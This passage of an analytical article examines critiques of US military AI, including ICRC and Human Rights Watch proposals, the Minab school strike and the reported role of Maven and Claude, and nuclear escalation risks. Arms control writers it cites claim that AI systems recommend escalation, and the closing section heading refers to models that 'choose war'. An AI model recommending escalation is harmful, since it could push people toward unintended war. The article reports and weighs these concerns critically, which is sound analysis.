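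Geairon also warns of an illusion of precision. Residents improvise repairs and aid workers use informal routes, and neither tends to appear in a database. A commander might therefore trust a precise forecast that omits the most serious harm. She adds that how militaries use such tools, and how the tools work, remains largely undocumented in public, so the substation is a hypothetical example of what software could do.

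Droege was more sceptical than the ICRC had been in its written submission. She reminded the Security Council that promoters had advertised chemical weapons in the First World War as more benign than artillery, and blinding lasers in the 1980s as less lethal than bullets. That history is a good reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't help much in judging decision-support software, because the software doesn't injure anyone by itself and an army could use it to call off an attack.

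Whether civilians benefit probably depends on what armies use the software for. The same sensors could be used to find reasons to strike a building or reasons to spare it. The ICRC wants governments to deliberately fund software that protects civilians. Trump said he expects AI to reduce civilian casualties, but none of the seven projects in the January memo has civilian protection as its stated purpose.

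### The recommendations on decision support

The ICRC attached 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems to its submission. It asks governments to decide, for each task, whether to use such a tool at all, and to restrict it to tasks for which they have rigorously tested and reviewed it. It doesn't ask them to ban the software in general.

Some of the recommendations use the word "must". People must check the software's output against other available intelligence and never treat it as the only basis for a legal judgment. States must legally review any decision-support system that is part of how they use a weapon. Such software must not be connected to nuclear command and control, or used to generate targets for weapons that attack people autonomously.

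Others say only what armed forces and developers "should" do. Developers should design screens that don't overwhelm users. They should test the software with realistic civilians and with an enemy who tries to deceive it, and test it again after any change that alters its function or effects. They should tell users if they have tested it only in simulation. Armed forces should train people to recognise automation bias, review what happened after each use, and have a way to suspend a system that causes problems.

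The recommendation that most directly opposes the drive for speed is also among the most cautiously worded. Armed forces "should consider" how to maintain what soldiers call tactical patience, which may mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for thought. Slowing down gives up some of the military advantage they bought the software for, but an army could keep most of it by doing so only where a mistake would be irreversible. For example, it might let the software sort thousands of images in seconds, then require an hour's review before anyone strikes a building.

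### The weapons the ICRC wants to ban

The ICRC has a separate, stricter position on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for new binding international rules. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and any whose users can't understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do.

The Red Cross would allow other autonomous weapons under tight limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only in places without civilians. Their users would have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. These conditions are stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, but a drone that hunts enemy radars for an hour over empty desert might well meet them.

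The ban on unpredictable weapons could extend to weapons with opaque AI models. The ICRC argues that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, because a user who can't explain its outputs lacks control over its effects. But engineers might test a missile's image recognition thousands of times and know its error rate very well without being able to explain any single result. The ICRC asks for both predictability and explainability, and a government that favours these weapons would probably offer only predictability.

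Decision-support software raises different problems from autonomous weapons, partly because armies can use it in so many ways. The same program might plan supply convoys and recommend targets. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that both kinds of system affect people's role in targeting, but named the scope of their use as a key difference. That helps to explain why the ICRC seeks bans on certain autonomous weapons but a long list of conditions for the software.

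On 25 August 2026, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres jointly renewed their 2023 appeal for rules on autonomous weapons, which had set a 2026 deadline. They warned that the world was close to letting machines target people on their own, which they called "a moral red line". They urged governments to act in November, when a decision on treaty negotiations was due. In *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, Larson (2026) reported for AFP that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

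Laurent Gisel of the ICRC stressed to reporters that the organization wanted to ban only unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, not all of them. Its appeal concerns weapons that attack without a person's approval, so it is the wrong document to cite against Project Maven or Agent Network.

### Has the ICRC criticised the United States?

The ICRC names no American AI policy in its submission, Droege's statement or its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. The submission could not have been a response to Hegseth, because it came nine months before the January memo. Droege's only American reference was a 1948 remark by General Bradley about nuclear weapons. The passages AFP quoted from the August appeal name no country. The ICRC may have raised its concerns with Washington privately, as it usually prefers to, but nobody outside those conversations could cite them.

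Guest posts on the ICRC's blog can give a different impression. A September 2024 post by Viveros Álvarez mentioned American, British and NATO defense strategies, and Geairon's post mentioned Project Maven. Both wrote for themselves, so quoting either as "the Red Cross" attributes an outsider's opinion to it.

Others have applied the argument to the United States. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warning that people "may rely too much on the system". The association adds that errors become more likely as review time shrinks, though it says AI's role in the strike on a girls' school in Minab is unclear. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) told Congress that federal law doesn't clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people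 without real human control.

The ICRC's recommendations conflict with the January memo in places. The ICRC wants developers to test a system again after any significant change, while Hegseth wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of release. Testers could satisfy both only by repeating their work within a month, with fewer colleagues than before. The Pentagon also hopes its Agent Network will give commanders new options within seconds. We can't infer from this how long a commander would then take to choose, which matters more for the ICRC's argument.

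The ICRC bases its call for legal reviews on Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified the protocol. American policy requires legal reviews of weapons anyway, but Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out software that only recommends a target. Congress may close part of this gap. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute reads a legislative proposal as requiring the Pentagon to have "some kind of governance" for the software it used to plan strikes on Iran.

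The legal premises apply to American officers as they do to anyone else, and the Pentagon's own documents show that it wants speed. But the premise that its officers have become rubber stamps comes from research and expert opinion about other people. It is a reasonable suspicion that the Pentagon could confirm or dispel with its own data.

### The call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch wants governments to stop using the software until they have fixed these problems. In a briefing for UN discussions in June 2026, it joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign in calling for an immediate moratorium on armed forces using AI of any kind, including generative models, "as the basis for targeting decisions". It also asked governments to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force.

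The moratorium would last until governments kept unreliable or unlawfully gathered data out of targeting and made systems predictable, explainable and traceable. Systems would also have to work at a speed and scale that their users can mentally cope with. This last condition is the most original because it could lead to an actual limit, such as a maximum number of targets per reviewer per day, though Human Rights Watch doesn't propose a number.

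How much the moratorium would forbid depends on what "the basis" means. If it means the only basis, the moratorium forbids little beyond what the ICRC's recommendations already rule out, and armies could keep using AI as one source among several. If it covers any AI output that contributes to choosing a target, the moratorium would stop most of what Project Maven does, and might also stop software that checks proposed targets against a list of hospitals. Human Rights Watch probably intends the broader meaning, since it doubts that people can properly question these outputs at all, but a government would want to know before it agreed. A military would also have trouble showing that it had stopped using AI this way if it can't tell whether it used AI in a given strike.

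Another coalition went further in the same month. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) asked companies and governments to stop providing AI for the military kill chain. More than 200 groups and advocates supported the statement and pointed to American strikes, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). They argued that keeping a "human in the loop" can't prevent the harm and may become a way of "rubber-stamping" killing. The ICRC says rubber-stamping might happen and recommends ways to prevent it. The coalition has in effect concluded that such safeguards won't work, a much stronger claim that would need much stronger evidence.

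### The September hearing

The argument reached Congress on 16 September 2026, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members, held a hearing on military AI. Its co-chairs, James McGovern and Chris Smith, wanted to examine whether existing law is enough for decision-support systems and autonomous targeting tools. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), acknowledged that experts disagree about this.

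The five witnesses were Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, because the software also shortens the time to intervene. They were concerned about both software that recommends targets and weapons that select their own targets.

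This challenges the Pentagon's usual assurance that a human is always in the loop. The witnesses doubt how much that human can do, and they could be right even if the assurance is entirely true. Two of the five witnesses came from organisations that had already called for a halt in June. None came from the Pentagon or a targeting software supplier. Such a witness might have been able to tell the members how long an officer typically spends on an approval.

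## The Iran strikes as evidence of harm to civilians

Critics of the Pentagon's use of AI cite the war with Iran more than any other case. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after Hegseth signed the January memo. Within about two hours, an American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. At the time, the American military was using AI to find and rank targets.

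People who cite the strike tend to conflate three claims: that the military used AI in the campaign, that AI helped select the school, and that the push for speed caused the mistake. The first is well established. The other two depend largely on anonymous officials, some of whom described an investigation that the Pentagon has not published.

### The strike and the investigations

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. Parents were on their way to fetch their children when the missile hit. The provincial governor said it hit about an hour after the bombing began, while by one father's account it was somewhat later, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

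Iranian state media first reported at least 175 deaths, then later said 168 children and 14 adults had died. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Amnesty International's figure of 156 matches the one from Minab's prosecutor, so it may not be a separate count.

Trump initially blamed Iran for the strike. On 11 March the New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Shalev, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged in May that the inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

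A general from outside CENTCOM reportedly submitted the investigation's findings in April, and CENTCOM has held them since. CNN's Cohen reported in July that the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike had not begun (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Cohen's sources called this unprecedented, and one described the Pentagon as "in damage control". A US official replied that the investigation had replaced the usual review and was slow because the failures went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings that month (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published them in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

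The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran finished first, and in September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would need. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report, the mission found that American forces had not updated their information about the school or confirmed that it was a military objective. The mission considered this worse than negligence because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd that killed or injured 22 civilians, though CENTCOM denies attacking the city that day.

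As reported, the war crime finding depends on what American forces knew and what they failed to check, so it would be just as damaging if they had used no AI.

### What AI did in the campaign

Cooper confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He said the tools could do in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". The main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven.

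While the military planned the campaign, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post. The Arms Control Association, citing statements by senior officials, reported that Maven also helped officers choose weapons.

Claude's role is less certain. The Post's sources said that Claude partly powered the American version of Maven. The New York Times described a smaller role, in which Claude doesn't create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The commander, Cooper, said publicly that AI was used but named neither Claude nor Maven, so the claim about Claude relies only on anonymous sources, though there are several.

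### Did Maven help to select the school?

The best evidence comes from a Bloomberg investigation published on 18 September, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Torpey (2026) summarised it for the technology site Gizmodo in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day of the strikes.

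If that is right, AI helped select the school by moving the site up the list. The building's military label came from American databases, not from AI. It had been there for years and was already wrong when Maven ranked the site.

The officials also said that some people at CENTCOM relied too much on Maven. These users expected it to flag old records and contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. This differs slightly from the Red Cross's idea of automation bias, because they assumed the software had made a check that nobody had made. Still, the officials' account is testimony about American officers in a real campaign, which the Red Cross argument lacked.

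In March, by contrast, officials told the New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame and thought it unlikely. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. Bloomberg's sources deserve somewhat more weight because they spoke six months later and had worked on the review. But the two accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because people left the wrong label in a database and software then turned the database into a list of targets without anyone noticing.

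Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. Since the strike, Palantir has added features that check for reasons to disqualify a target, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was technically possible and the Minab record was not the only faulty one.

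The military might well have hit the school without Maven. Amnesty found that guided weapons struck 12 other structures in the adjacent compound, and the school was still on file as a military site. The timing may have mattered more, since parents were already collecting their children when the missile hit, and the building would probably have been much emptier the next day. It is still unknown whether Maven's ranking or a commander's own plan put the site in the first wave.

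David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Hardly anyone disputes this, but the critics are asking how much that person checked.

### An old mistake in the database

The school building had stopped looking like part of a base long before the war. It was fenced off and given separate entrances between 2013 and 2016, according to a New York Times analysis of satellite images. By 2018 the images showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

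An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The people who planned the strike never saw the analyst's remarks, Torpey writes. In July 2026, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the target list for years after this warning and what formal procedure analysts have for raising such concerns.

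It is unclear what the military thought the building was. One source told the Washington Post that it was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the area.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had a similar cause. The CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were "spread thin". That explanation would fit Minab quite well, and it doesn't depend on Maven or the January memo. The DIA had also treated Iran's navy as a lower priority than its missiles, according to the New York Times, so records about naval sites may have received less attention.

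A bad record explains how the school got onto a list, but not why nobody removed it in 2026. When the DIA's data are old, officers are supposed to check them against recent satellite imagery. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the military often works from outdated imagery, but that a targeter should treat it only as a starting point. He called the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Just Security largely agreed on the facts, noting that the building's civilian use was visible in public satellite images by February.

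### Did haste let the mistake through?

CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of its sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school in Minab. The warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and that the pace left less time for extra confirmation.

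This is the critics' strongest evidence. If the reports are accurate, haste removed the best chance of correcting the error, although it didn't cause the error. Because the United States chose when to start the war, its commanders would find it hard to argue that the enemy had left them no time to check a building that had been on file for years.

CNN and Bloomberg differ on whether users were warned about old data. CNN reported that a system warned them and commanders overrode it, while Bloomberg reported that people expected a warning from Maven and apparently didn't get one. Both accounts could be true of different people using different screens, but the problems they describe call for different remedies. Commanders who ignore a warning need a rule that forbids it, or at least a superior who asks about it, whereas analysts who wrongly expect a warning need better training or better software.

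The strike is weak evidence about the January memo, because none of these reports shows that the memo changed how CENTCOM checked its targets in the 50 days before the bombing. The memo is about how fast the Pentagon adopts AI, while CNN's sources described a rush to prepare for a particular war. The military had also been using Maven for years before Hegseth signed the memo. The strike is better evidence of what can happen when a military that values speed connects fast software to old records.

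Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the main problem is AI amplifying failures that already exist, and that asking whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target is too narrow. In a slow process, a bad record might sit unused for years, or someone might notice the problem while preparing the strike. Software that builds a target list in minutes uses all the bad records at once.

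The Decoder reports that some targeting experts instead hope more AI will reduce such errors, for example by checking each target against public services such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person. Such a check would probably have flagged the Minab school, but it would be less useful for a clinic that appears on no public map. Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, told the Washington Post that getting current and accurate data into a model is "your biggest challenge".

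### A thousand targets in a day

Critics often treat the scale of the opening attack as proof of hasty review. Defense One (2026) reported, based on military statements, that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A single team reviewing 1,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each.

No military would work that way. If fifty teams split the targets, each would have 20, or 72 minutes per target. Fifty teams is not an absurd guess, since the New York Times reports that the DIA and its sister agency for satellite imagery have "dozens, even hundreds" of analysts at commands such as CENTCOM.

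The calculation changes much more if the work began before the war. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack resulted from "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* reports that he also said ground-launched weapons had hit "hundreds of preplanned targets". The table uses invented staffing figures to show how much the assumptions matter.

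| Assumption | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One team reviews 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| Fifty teams review 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 72 minutes |
| Fifty teams review 1,000 targets over thirty ten-hour days | 15 hours |
| Fifty teams review 10,000 candidates over the same thirty days | 90 minutes |

The last row allows for planners examining more sites than they strike on the first day, as they usually do. Israel's military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets. By 11 March, they had hit 8,900 targets between them. If they had spent 9,000 hours, that would be about an hour per target, or less if the lists included sites they never attacked.

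Later figures also suggest that much of the first day's target list existed beforehand. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* puts the two-day total at a little over 1,250, so the second day added perhaps 250. That difference is rough because the first-day and two-day totals are both minimums. One would expect such a sharp drop if the military had used up a prepared list and then had to find new targets.

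The first-day figure is especially unhelpful for Minab because staff almost certainly approved the site before the 24 hours began. The missile hit the school within about two hours of the first strikes, and staff had already put the site through Maven as a candidate for day one. It also matters more how recently the site was properly checked than how long the check took. An analyst could have spent a week on the site in 2012, correctly concluded that it belonged to the navy, and left a record that was dangerously wrong by 2026.

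More strikes can still mean more harm to civilians even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose one target in a thousand is a civilian building that the military has misidentified. A campaign against 100 targets would probably include none. The United States had struck more than 13,000 targets by 6 April, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), and at that rate about 13 would be such buildings. The real rate is unknown, and Minab may be unusual because so many journalists and investigators examined it.

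The Pentagon could settle most of this with records that it probably holds:

- The date of the newest image and intelligence report behind each first-day target would show how many other targets rested on old data.
- Logs from Maven and the target-development platform would show when each warning appeared, who dismissed it, and how long the reviewer had the file open.
- The number of Maven's recommendations that officers rejected would show whether their review changed anything.
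- The approval file for the Minab site would name the commander who signed it and any legal adviser who reviewed it.

A comparison with an earlier, slower campaign would help most. If officers checked old targets just as rarely when they had plenty of time, speed was probably not the main cause.

### How campaign groups use the case

The Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026) opens with the Minab strike. The committee is a Quaker lobbying group in Washington that has joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Writing in November, it acknowledged that the official investigation was continuing and said that overreliance on AI "may be partly to blame", which fairly summarizes the Bloomberg report. The committee called the strike one of many reasons to challenge the Pentagon's growing use of AI in targeting and weapons, and complained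 that the deaths had not slowed the Pentagon down.

The group also brings up the new Autonomous Warfare Command and calls for rules that ensure meaningful human control. The Minab strike is weaker evidence for such rules, because a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates approved by an officer is not an autonomous weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have stopped the strike. The case involves decision-support software, which most of the proposed treaty rules do not cover.

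The Dutch peace organisation PAX's proposal fits better. *When algorithms go to war* calls for a moratorium that covers decision-support systems, much like the one Stop Killer Robots wants. This would have kept Maven out of the Iran strikes, but officers would still have had the DIA's outdated record to use with slower tools.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded to the first findings in March by arguing that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and it called for reform and accountability in the US military. This argument is about the failure to check the intelligence, not about AI, so it would hold even if the Pentagon's report cleared Maven completely.

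### "No stupid rules of engagement"

Critics also use the war to argue that the Pentagon's leaders care less about civilians than their predecessors did. PAX points to Hegseth's disdain for what he called "stupid rules of engagement", which PAX says are designed to minimise civilian harm.

That description is PAX's own. Rules of engagement are orders on when, where and how troops may use force. Some protect civilians and are often stricter than the law of war, while others keep troops from provoking a third country or hitting their own side. The radio station WCBM reported that Hegseth made the remark at a briefing on 2 March, where he promised a campaign with "maximum authorities". He listed the rules alongside nation-building, democracy-building and "politically correct wars", and didn't say which rules he meant. In the same speech he called the air campaign the most lethal and precise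 in history.

It is reasonable to suspect that Hegseth meant limits that protect civilians, since politicians who want more lethality usually complain about those rules. But this is an inference from a slogan, and a commander who dropped such limits would still have to obey the law of war. The remark also has little direct connection to Minab. Hegseth made it two days after the strike, and even strict rules of engagement normally let forces attack an enemy naval base, which they apparently thought the building was. Only a rule requiring recent confirmation of each target would have helped.

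He later told *60 Minutes* that the United States never targets civilians. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the critics, who mostly accuse the military of failing to find out that the building was a school.

The Pentagon's staffing decisions are better evidence of its priorities than Hegseth's speeches. Torpey reports that its teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 percent over recent years, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

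These figures come from a secondhand account, and "over recent years" leaves unclear how much of the cut happened under Hegseth. If they are correct, the military's conduct shows what PAX could only infer from a phrase. CENTCOM's one remaining specialist could not have looked at 1,000 targets in a day. Even with thirty ten-hour days before the war, that person would have had 18 minutes for each target, while the former team of ten would have had three hours.

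Three hours would have been more than enough time to find the school's website. But perhaps no one would have asked the team to look, and commanders who had already bypassed warnings about old data might not have listened to its answer.

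## The arms control argument about escalation and nuclear command

In the Minab strike, software turned an outdated database label into a target before anyone noticed the mistake. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but arms control experts fear that a similar mistake in a crisis between nuclear-armed states could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted, even if no machine has the authority to launch anything.

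Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, called nuclear command the military use of AI that deserves "our greatest concern" in *AI Goes to War* (2026), an article for The Nation. The association's executive director, Daryl Kimball, made a fuller case in a July speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), and in a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). Together they argue that:

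1. AI shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis.
2. AI systems make errors or recommend escalation.
3. Militaries are putting these systems into nuclear command and control, or passing their output to the people who run it.
4. The risk of an unintended nuclear war therefore rises.

Klare concentrates on the second and third premises, and Kimball covers all four. The argument is older than the January memo. In November 2024, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* warned that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems create "new pathways for nuclear escalation". So Hegseth's drive for speed could worsen a danger that already existed.

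### A false alarm with a person at every step

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapons, from the equipment, procedures and people that make it possible. The military calls the latter NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). Many more systems not counted as nuclear also supply information to the people who advise the president.

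Suppose American forces are fighting a conventional war against a country that has mobile nuclear missiles. An error could travel like this:

1. An image-recognition model mistakes a convoy of crane trucks for missile launchers leaving their base.
2. Software that merges intelligence from many sources combines this sighting with an unrelated drop in radio traffic and raises its estimate that the country is preparing to launch.
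3. An officer uses a language model to summarise the day's intelligence. The summary mentions "multiple indicators" of launch preparations but leaves out how uncertain the sighting was.
4. Staff who monitor nuclear threats read the summary as an ordinary intelligence report, because nothing tells them that AI helped to write it.
5. They advise the president to put bombers on alert, and the president agrees.
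6. The other country sees the bombers, fears an attack and really does move its launchers. American sensors detect this correctly, and it looks like confirmation of the first report.

People make every decision here, and by the end both governments are reacting to something real. The error also gets harder to find as it moves up the chain of command. An analyst who opened the original image might have spotted the cranes, but the president's advisers see only the conclusion drawn from it.

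The scenario is invented, but it follows Shanahan's account of how errors could spread between connected systems and reach officials who don't know that AI shaped their information. He concedes that some of these effects might not differ much from those before AI. Staff have always written some bad summaries and passed on some bad reports. AI adds more connections between systems, leaves less time at each one and reduces the number of people who look at the original evidence.

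Conventional targeting software could also cause escalation more directly. It might recommend striking a radar or command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, an overlap experts call entanglement. An officer might then approve a lawful conventional strike that the enemy mistakes for the start of an attempt to disarm it. Kimball adds that a cyberattack on a conventional command network could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal if the two share equipment, as the Pentagon plans for them to do.

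In his editorial, Kimball wrote that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during its 2025 war with Pakistan. He gave no details and did not show that AI chose the targets. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so the case suggests that such strikes happen but not that they usually escalate.

### Shanahan's speech

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, ran Project Maven and then became the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In 2019, while still director, he called himself as strong a proponent of military AI as anyone could find, but made an exception for nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019).

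The Arms Control Association invited Jack Shanahan to speak in Washington on 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) treated the anniversary as a reminder that reasonable assumptions can turn out terribly wrong. The country recovered from those attacks, he said, but after some nuclear failures "there may not be a second chance".

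His main point was that AI may pose a greater danger by speeding up decisions, changing what commanders believe to be true and increasingly acting on people's behalf than by gaining authority over nuclear weapons. He thinks the debate about machines and launch authority is serious but can distract from what happens in ordinary intelligence and command systems. He believes that nobody understands the interactions in those systems well, and that the past year's progress in AI has made them riskier.

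Shanahan also said that the most advanced models add to automation bias and bring a more insidious problem he called "epistemic capture". The phrase suggests a commander who relies on a machine for the whole picture of a crisis, not just the answer to one question. Such a commander would have little to check the machine against. A second analyst or sensor wouldn't help much if both reports had passed through the same model.

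He does not oppose all uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise. In the 2025 article, which he revisited in the speech, he expected it to be very useful in warhead design, weapon safety and security, and scientific research, and accepted that it might improve early warning and arms control monitoring. He says he wants to understand AI's side effects, not halt its adoption.

His recommendations in that article were mostly about finding out where AI is and what it does:

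- Military and intelligence leaders should start detailed studies of how AI anywhere in the armed forces could affect nuclear decisions, and keep them up to date.
- Analysts should disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.
- People should set clear limits on what AI agents must do and must not do.
- Governments should prohibit particular uses if the studies show that the combined effects are too dangerous.

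Disclosure has become harder since Shanahan proposed it, because so many staff can now use commercial models through GenAI.mil. An analyst can report using one, but might not know that the author of an earlier report did too. Shanahan also thought it highly likely that the military would eventually adopt AI agents, and four months later Hegseth announced Agent Network.

In September he welcomed the 2024 agreement between Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. He called it an "important starting point" and hoped that Trump and Xi would begin to turn it into concrete measures. His argument is an expert's account of what could go wrong, and he cites no case in which AI misled a nuclear commander. It still deserves weight because he knows how these systems work and spent years promoting them.

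### Time lost and time gained

Shanahan's article also shows why the claim about lost time needs qualifying. A president who plans to launch before enemy missiles arrive may have only minutes to decide, but in other crises leaders may have days or weeks. AI can speed up a conventional war, though not the missiles themselves, so that leaders face a nuclear decision sooner and with less understanding of how they got there.

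People inside the Pentagon's own education system accept part of the critics' argument. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies, finds that AI shortens the cycle of sensing, analysis and response, including for strategic decisions. It adds that AI systems filter information and so shape the options commanders think they have.

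AI could also make leaders feel that they have less time. If an enemy could use it to track submarines and mobile launchers continuously, a government might doubt that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, which would give it a reason to fire early. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind in AI may push states toward launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before anything explodes. The fear can have this effect even if the rival's technology doesn't work.

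Defenders reply that AI could give leaders more time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* includes this possibility alongside the dangers. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the president has to decide by the 25th minute for the order to get out. If staff need ten minutes to confirm the warning, the president has 15 minutes left to decide, but software that cut confirmation to four minutes would leave 21.

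Better tools might also reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already semi-automated, and that AI could improve how staff process and verify what those systems detect. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also supports limited use. It quotes Shanahan on both the stabilising and the destabilising effects. He judged that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions or less human involvement in launches probably outweigh the benefits, but he was not judging every use of AI.

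The reply has merit, but whether the president gets the six extra minutes depends on the procedures around the software. Officials might use them to run a second check or to prepare a launch sooner. If the software confirms a false warning in four minutes, the president has more time to question it but may feel less need to do so.

Neither side has much evidence. FAS (2025) describes a workshop that the federation held for 30 nuclear and AI specialists. A central concern there was that nobody had tested the assumed benefits of AI against alternatives that might achieve the same with less risk. One such alternative is to make sure that enough weapons would survive an attack, for instance on submarines. A president who trusts that they would survive can take longer to decide and has less need for faster software.

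Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that stability will depend fundamentally on whether each side can still strike back after an attack. He also lists miscalculation by machines, accidents and the speed of AI-enabled warfare among the risks. If he is right, AI that finds submarines would be more dangerous than AI that summarises intelligence, and the critics spend too much time on the latter.

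### Errors, and models that choose war

Warning systems are already known to make errors. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (2026) uses the incident as a precedent for worries about automation bias. It is a better example of machine error than of automation bias, because Petrov didn't defer to the machine. He had his own reasons to doubt it, and epistemic capture would take such reasons away.

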